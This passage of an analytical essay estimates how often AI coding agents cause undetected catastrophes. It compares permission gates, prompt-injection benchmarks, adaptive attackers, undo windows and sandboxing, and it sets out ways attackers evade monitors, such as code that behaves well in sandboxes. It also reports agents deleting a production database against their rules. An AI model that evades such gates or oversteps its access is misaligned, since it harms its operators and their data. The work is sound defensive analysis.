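The zero mostly reflects how the models behaved without the gate. If the 0.09% is an average over 720 runs for each of the three models, only about two attacks succeeded with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had about 137 successful attacks to stop and let through about 42, or 31%. The test therefore doesn't show which company has the better gate.

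A company whose model is easier to fool depends much more on its gate. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding agents on tasks that contained planted traps. Attacks succeeded in 29.2% of runs with the agents' confirmation steps in place and in 95.6% when those steps were skipped.

The attackers had tuned Trajectory Labs' scenarios against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so no model in the table faced attacks tuned against it specifically. Both products used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI put into their own. OpenAI has released a new version of its reviewer since the test.

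As calculated earlier, zero successes in 720 runs puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4% if all the runs were independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. The 0.4% limit is too optimistic because successes cluster in a few scenarios. In a similar browser test of Fable 5.1, reported in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, and all 29 fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios.

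Another browser test, which Anthropic ran itself for the Opus 5 system card, is more informative about the gate because the models it protected were more vulnerable to attack. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of 1,290 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.7% of 1,290 on Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5. The probe and classifier together let through about one in 790 (0.13%) of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

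That is below the company's 0.4% ceiling for accidents and is the best result for any gate so far. But the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 came from only 81 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one case, a single miss among 81 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Anthropic also doesn't report that anyone revised these attacks after seeing auto mode block them.

All these limits apply only to further attacks like those tested. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, writes that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in late August that he claims works 80% of the time. His claim is consistent with the test's result of zero, because his attack was not in Trajectory Labs' set.

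Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier more directly in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and found that auto mode missed 12% of them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell to 7%.

The 7% covers the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a second set that Apollo had withheld. On the withheld set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12% of that set, the stronger one missed just under 8%, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks that Anthropic had seen.

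Apollo apparently used the same held-back attacks before and after the change. This is a fair test of the repair, but it doesn't account for attackers studying the stronger classifier and looking for new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### How defences fare when attackers adapt

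*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their methods after seeing each defence at work. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but a search program beat them more than 95% of the time.

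Those were mostly research prototypes, and the attackers had large amounts of computing power, so we can't use the result to predict how a commercial gate would do. But it does show that a low rate against fixed attacks can be poor evidence of security.

Anthropic's September card has a similar result for current models. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the earlier version. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended reasoning on.

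| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Reduction from probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of attempts by one attacker but 9% of attempts by a stronger one, with everything else unchanged. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 tries.

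The last column suggests that the layers of defence don't fail independently. If they did, the probes would remove about the same share of successful attacks for every model. They removed 80% for Opus 5 but only 19% for Sonnet 5, the model that was hardest to fool. Perhaps the few attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 could also get past the probes. An operator who measured the probes on Opus 5 and applied the 80% to Sonnet 5 would expect about 4% of attacks to succeed, but almost 16% did.

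Anthropic runs a separate safety classifier for requests related to hacking, and when it triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard for hacking requests had therefore increased exposure to the attacks being tested, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

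These tests deliberately favor the attacker. Shade trained on the test scenarios and got 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agents and risks discovery with every try. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and the exact action they had to cause. The coding test also left out auto mode's action classifier, which would presumably have stopped some of the attacks.

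However, attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark included 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. Those attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Finding attacks is also inexpensive. The contest had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 in prize money per attack.

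A model's measured resistance can also decline while the model stays the same. In July, an attacker with 15 tries at Gray Swan's newer benchmark had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. In September, after Gray Swan added newer attacks and scenarios, the chance was 4.8%. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the September run also allowed Opus 4.8 as a substitute.

### Adding 200 attacks a year

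Suppose the 500-developer company also faces 200 attacks a year, each of which would be catastrophic if it succeeded. Both the company and the number of attacks are invented. That is eight attacks per million gated actions, compared with one accidental attempt. The table applies the published rates to these attacks and excludes accidents. If each catastrophe costs $1 million, the last column also gives the expected yearly loss in millions of dollars.

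| Source of the rate | Share of attacks that succeed | Undetected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, upper limit with 720 independent runs | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Public contest, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Trajectory Labs, upper limit with 72 independent scenarios | 4% | 8 |
| Trajectory Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer | 5.83% | 12 |
| Apollo Research, auto mode after hardening | 7% | 14 |
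| Public contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 17 |
| Apollo Research, auto mode before hardening | 12% | 24 |
| Stronger Shade, Opus 5 with probes | 18.2% | 36 |
| Stronger Shade, Opus 5 without probes | 90.9% | 182 |

The company tolerates 0.1 undetected catastrophes a year from all causes, and the smallest figure in the table is eight times that. Trajectory Labs observed a rate of zero, which would meet the tolerance if it were the true rate, but the test was far too small to establish that. At auto mode's measured miss rate of 17%, accidents add 4.25 catastrophes a year to every row.

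The figures in Apollo's rows are probably too high for this purpose, because its attacks started from an agent that was already taking the harmful action. If only one attack in ten steered the agent that far, a 7% miss rate would mean 1.4 catastrophes a year instead of 14. The Shade rows assume an attacker who could practise on something very close to the company's setup, which fits a former employee better than a stranger.

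With both accidents and attacks, the company's limit becomes

25*m* + 200*a* ≤ 0.1

where *m* is the miss rate on accidents and *a* the share of attacks that succeed. A gate that misses 0.4% of accidents uses up the whole tolerance and leaves no room for attacks. If the company splits the tolerance evenly, *m* can be at most 0.2% and *a* at most 0.025%, or one attack in 4,000. To show that with no successes in a test, it would need 12,000 independent attacks, and the result would hold only for attackers no better than the ones in the test.

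The 200 attacks may not be independent, since one poisoned web page could reach 200 of the company's agents in an afternoon. At a success rate of 0.4%, the company expects 0.8 catastrophes a year whether or not the attacks are independent. If they are, it has a 55% chance of at least one catastrophe that year. If all 200 agents read the same text and react identically, the chance is only 0.4%, but a successful attack would cause 200 catastrophes at once.

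The company can't keep the number of attacks at 200 either. At a 7% success rate, two attacks a year would exceed its tolerance, and one published method could lead to hundreds. Unless the company limits what a hijacked agent can reach, its expected loss depends on how many people try to hijack it.

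## Making up the shortfall with other safeguards

Nobody has shown that a gate meets the company's 0.4% ceiling, but the company doesn't have to rely on the gate alone. The expected number of undetected catastrophes is *N* × *p* × *m*, and the gate determines only *m*. Narrower permissions lower *p*, because they leave agents fewer ways to do catastrophic harm. An undo window, a period in which somebody can still cancel or reverse an action, keeps some of the actions the gate misses from doing lasting damage.

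Suppose a share *s* of attempts remains after the company narrows its agents' permissions, and nobody could reverse a share *u* of those. The ceiling becomes

*m* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *p* × *s* × *u*)

The table assumes that narrower permissions remove 90% of attempts and that undo windows make 90% of the rest recoverable. Both percentages are invented.

| Safeguards besides the gate | Irreversible attempts a year | Miss ceiling | Undetected catastrophes a year at a 17% miss rate |
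|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.4% | 4.25 |
| Narrower permissions | 2.5 | 4% | 0.43 |
| Narrower permissions and undo windows | 0.25 | 40% | 0.04 |

With both safeguards, a gate that misses 17% of attempts would let through about one catastrophe in 24 years. To be 95% sure of having none in ten years, the company would need a gate that misses at most 2% of attempts.

A looser ceiling on the miss rate is also much easier to test. Showing that the rate is below 40% takes six catches without a miss, compared with 750 for a rate below 0.4%. The safety case then depends on the two 90% figures, which are easier to check than a classifier's judgment. A company can list what each credential permits, and delete a test database to see whether anyone can restore it.

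### Narrower permissions

Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, offers tokens that work across a whole account, one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS token had account-wide access, and that Railway's set-up process made this the easiest kind to create. A narrower token would have limited how much an agent could destroy, even if it didn't prevent the attempt. But these levels restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a project token made for managing production web domains might still have allowed the deletion.

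Aaron Rose, a security researcher at Check Point, argues in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent should have its own account with only the permissions it needs. An agent that borrows a developer's account can do whatever the developer can, including things the developer has forgotten about.

OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting access could help. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux describes a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, mostly when users had given Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model had tried to point the setting that names the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A sandbox confined to the project folder should have contained that error. Sottiaux doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode, so we can't tell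 from his note what share of such accidents a sandbox prevents.

Permissions also tend to widen again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing. If the share of attempts that permissions let through rose from 10% to 30%, the 40% ceiling on the gate's miss rate would fall to about 13%, and a gate with a 17% miss rate would no longer be good enough.

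### The attempts that remain

Comparing a 17% miss rate with a 40% ceiling assumes that the gate's miss rate is the same for the remaining attempts as it was for the original ones. It may be higher. Permissions mostly remove attempts by agents that didn't need production access. The agents that keep access change live systems as part of their work, so their dangerous commands look more like their ordinary ones.

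Suppose the gate misses 5% of the 20 blatant attempts the company sees each year and 65% of the five that look routine, which gives the 17% overall miss rate. If the other safeguards leave 0.25 attempts a year and all of them look routine, the gate will let through about 0.16 catastrophes a year, more than the company tolerates. The gate's miss rate stays within the 40% ceiling only if routine-looking attempts make up no more than about 58% of those that remain.

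The harmful actions that undo windows can't reverse may be ones the gate is better at catching. Undo windows work well for deletions and hardly at all for leaks, and in Anthropic's tests auto mode missed a smaller share of synthetic leaks than of real overeager actions. The company should therefore test the gate on the kinds of attempt its other safeguards let through.

### Undo windows

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab) describes the company's 48-hour delay on deletions. A deletion request starts a background process that marks the storage volume with its scheduled deletion time, emails the administrators and waits. If somebody cancels within 48 hours, the process clears the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it permanently deletes the data.

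Until the week of the PocketOS incident, the delay applied only to deletions made through Railway's dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the programming interface on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Agents mostly bypassed the delay because they use the programming interface. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups.

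An agent must not be able to shorten the window either. In the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked Railway in August to remove an unwanted volume immediately, and the company's support bot answered that nobody could speed up the deletion. That is inconvenient for the customer, but if an administrator's token could cancel the delay, it would offer little protection from an agent that had found such a token.

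The share of attempts that an undo window makes recoverable is the product of three shares: the share of attempts it covers, the share of those that somebody notices in time, and the share of those that are then successfully restored. All three have to be high for the product to reach 90%, for example 95%, 97% and 98%. If people noticed only 80% in time, the recoverable share would fall to about 74%. The company's ceiling on the gate's miss rate would then be about 16% instead of 40%, and a gate that misses 17% would again exceed it.

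Noticing in time is probably the weakest of the three. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday, and a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. The company's founder knew within a day because the live system had stopped working, but weeks could pass before anyone noticed that an old archive was gone. An operator should therefore base the length of the window on how often people use the data.

Restoration can also fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes taking a volume that was awaiting deletion, attaching it to a running service, and still being unable to read its files. There may have been a better way to restore the volume, but a company should find that out in a drill.

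Nobody can undo a leak, and recovering a payment or an email depends on the recipient. A company can sometimes delay these actions, for example by holding an agent's payments until the end of the day, but the delay helps only if somebody checks the payments before they go out.

### Layered gates

If an action must pass two gates, the combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, provided that the gates miss attempts independently. Gates that miss 17% and 10% of attempts would together miss 1.7%. That is four times the company's original ceiling, but well below the 4% ceiling that applies once narrower permissions remove 90% of attempts.

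False alarms from the two gates roughly add up. If the gates stopped 0.4% and 1% of acceptable actions, together they would stop up to 1.4%, or 1,400 a day at the company. If the second gate can overrule the first, as in auto mode's two stages, false alarms fall and misses rise.

Independence is a strong assumption for two language models that read the same text. Suppose some attempts rest on a false belief that neither gate can detect, so both always miss them, and the gates fail independently on the rest. The table varies the share of attempts that both always miss, while holding the individual miss rates at 17% and 10%.

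| Attempts that both gates always miss | Combined miss rate | Undetected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5 |

In the 5% row, the first gate's other misses make up 12% of all attempts, or 12.6% of the 95% that the shared flaw doesn't affect. The second gate's other misses make up 5% of all attempts, or 5.3% of that 95%. Both gates miss 12.6% × 5.3% of those attempts, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to the 5% they always miss. A shared flaw in one attempt in 20 therefore more than triples the combined miss rate. At 10%, adding the weaker gate doesn't lower the miss rate.

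In Anthropic's study of paid testers, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the testers and auto mode, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their misses had been independent.

A second gate helps most when it has evidence the first one lacked. Using a different company's model for the second gate may help somewhat, but neither model can determine from the words "make clean" what a project's Makefile will delete.

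### Judging what a command did

Caper, a system that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works. It then runs the command there with the network off, records what the command does and holds back the output.

The raw record is far too long to be useful, so Caper reduces it to a short report with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists the command's output, file changes, attempts to connect to other machines, and reads of passwords or other protected data. A separate model reads the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent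 the reason.

In one test, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with "make migrate", a command that also dropped three tables. Auto mode let the command through, but the approver blocked it when Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other approvers on their 102 dangerous tasks and the safe twins. The other approvers included CARE, which relies mainly on fixed rules, and the safety models TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

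| Approver | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 67.6% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

The approvers that read only text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins about equally often, so their *d′* is about zero. Caper's rates give a *d′* of about 3.3. The row for Caper inside Claude Code gives the fairest comparison with auto mode, because both used the same software, agent and approving model. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On the broader SABER tasks, the same change cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0%, and with Caper in its own software, harm was 6.7%.

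Most of that improvement on SABER came from the tasks involving leaks and code tampering. The harm rate in the leak tasks fell from 18.5% with auto mode to 4.3% with Caper. In the data-destruction tasks, which are closest to the PocketOS case, it was 13.0% with auto mode and 14.3% with Caper, a difference of about one task. A report that a table has disappeared doesn't establish whether the user wanted to delete it.

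An approver could instead try to get the same benefit by reading the code first. When Wu and colleagues had a model follow the files that a command refers to and predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program that nobody could read. An agent that rates the stakes of a command before running it has to rely on the same kind of prediction.

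Showing an agent the real effects of its actions afterwards wasn't enough either. Agents on YoloFS undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, but they finished only 22.5% of the tasks safely, compared with 60.8% under Caper. On SABER, slightly more harm remained with YoloFS than with no approver, because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

Caper's 7.8% harm rate is nearly 20 times the company's original ceiling. It comes from only 102 tasks, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.7%. The true uncertainty is greater because the tasks are variations on 13 small projects. The results also depend on the approving model. With a weaker one, the effects report led to far fewer false blocks, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

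A more serious limit is that Caper can restore only what is inside the container. It would have reported that the PocketOS agent was trying to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete a live database, because the deletion would have happened on Railway's machines. Wu and colleagues suggest answering such requests with placeholder responses during the trial run, which reveals the request but not its consequences. Undo windows at the hosting company and trial runs on the developer's machine therefore cover different actions.

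None of the tests included an attacker who had adapted to Caper. Such an attacker could write code that behaves well when it detects a sandbox, delays its harm, or spreads the harm over several innocent-looking commands. Text planted in a file could also reach the approver through the report.

### Whether a classifier or isolation should carry the main burden

Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent decides to do. Anthropic's case for using a classifier instead rests mostly on what developers will tolerate. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Developers who don't want that work can turn off all permission checks, and Anthropic built auto mode, which uses the classifier, mainly for them. It argues that even an imperfect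 classifier can make these developers much safer.

A numerical example gives this argument some support. Suppose isolation prevents 99% of catastrophic attempts, but the company's developers skip it in a quarter of their sessions and have no other gate. About 6.4 attempts a year would succeed, compared with 4.25 if everyone used a gate with a 17% miss rate. Isolation also can't determine whether the user consented to an action. An agent that has to deploy to production needs production access, and a boundary that allows this may also allow it to deploy the wrong thing.

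By contrast, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, says he is unconvinced by defences against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). He wants sandboxes that use fixed rules to restrict files and network connections, and writes, "I trust those a whole lot more". He also points out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install software packages that a project already lists, so a poisoned update to one of them could get through.

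In August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He was more worried about attackers than accidents. If a package came with instructions for an agent to run a malicious helper program, he didn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent the resulting theft. He concluded that he should run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

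Later that month, after Johann Rehberger reported his attack on auto mode, Willison agreed with him that a sandbox is the only safe option if an attacker might take an interest. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, but these let the attack continue.

An attacker can't argue with isolation, which is perhaps a better reason to prefer it than Willison's objection to non-determinism. A gate that missed one attempt in a million at random would be fine, and a badly configured sandbox fails the same way every time. If isolation let only two of the 200 yearly attacks on the company reach an agent that could do something catastrophic, a 7% success rate would produce 0.14 catastrophes a year instead of 14. The company would benefit from that reduction even if it didn't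 know how good the attackers were.

Both sides support isolation. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends isolation alongside its permission modes and tells users who switch off permission prompts to work inside a container or virtual machine. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes and quotes its point that nobody can steal credentials that never enter a sandbox. He has also worked on the maintenance problem, and his *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes a sandbox with a list of permitted websites and a way for an agent to use a password without seeing it. But if that list includes the company's hosting provider, the agent may still be able to send the provider a deletion request.

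The company should rely mainly on isolation to prevent catastrophic actions, and it has to enforce isolation centrally so that developers can't skip it. The classifier is more useful for ordinary damage and for dangerous actions that agents need permission to take.

### Sorting actions

An operator can sort its agents' actions by the worst result each action could have given the agents' actual access, whether any agent needs to take it, and whether someone could reverse it.

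Developers can **forbid** catastrophic actions that no agent needs to take. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of interviews with Anthropic's customers, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block recursive deletions in their settings. The rules that the PocketOS agent ignored were only instructions, but Claude Code enforces these settings whatever the model decides, even when a user bypasses permission prompts. However, a rule against a particular command won't stop a script that does the same thing, so it is safer to remove the credential as well.

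Catastrophic actions that agents do need are best made reversible wherever possible. A company can delay deletions, keep backups under an account that no agent can reach, and run local commands from a snapshot. It can then rely on the gate for these actions, because most of the gate's misses will be recoverable.

**A person should review** any action that is necessary but potentially catastrophic and irreversible, such as a large payment or a transfer of customer data outside the company. One engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks every call himself, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A full-time reviewer who spends ten minutes on each request can handle 48 a day, so the 500-developer company can send that reviewer at most about one gated action in 2,000.

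An agent should decide alone only on actions whose worst result falls below the company's severity cut-off, such as running tests or changing a throwaway database. For any other action, its judgment of the stakes can be a reason to add a check but never to remove one. The existing checks then still apply if the agent wrongly rates an action as safe, and wrongly rating one as dangerous wastes some time.

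The last step is to add up the remaining risk. In this invented example, forgotten credentials still allow 1% of the forbidden attempts, and undo windows fail for 10% of the attempts they cover. The gate misses 17% of attempts, and the reviewer independently misses 10%.

| Treatment | Attempts a year | Still able to do irreversible harm | Miss rate | Undetected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
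| Forbid | 20 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.034 |
| Make reversible | 4 | 0.4 | 17% | 0.068 |
| Send to a person | 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| Leave to the agent | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 1.6 | | 0.119 |

The company is still slightly over its tolerance of 0.1, before counting any attacks. Halving the failures of its undo windows would cut the total to 0.085. But if the reviewer missed only actions that the gate also misses, the single attempt sent to a person would account for 0.1 by itself, and the total would be about 0.2.

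The zero in the fourth row depends on sorting the actions correctly. Before April 2026, PocketOS's founder would probably have put anything done with his domain-management token in that row.
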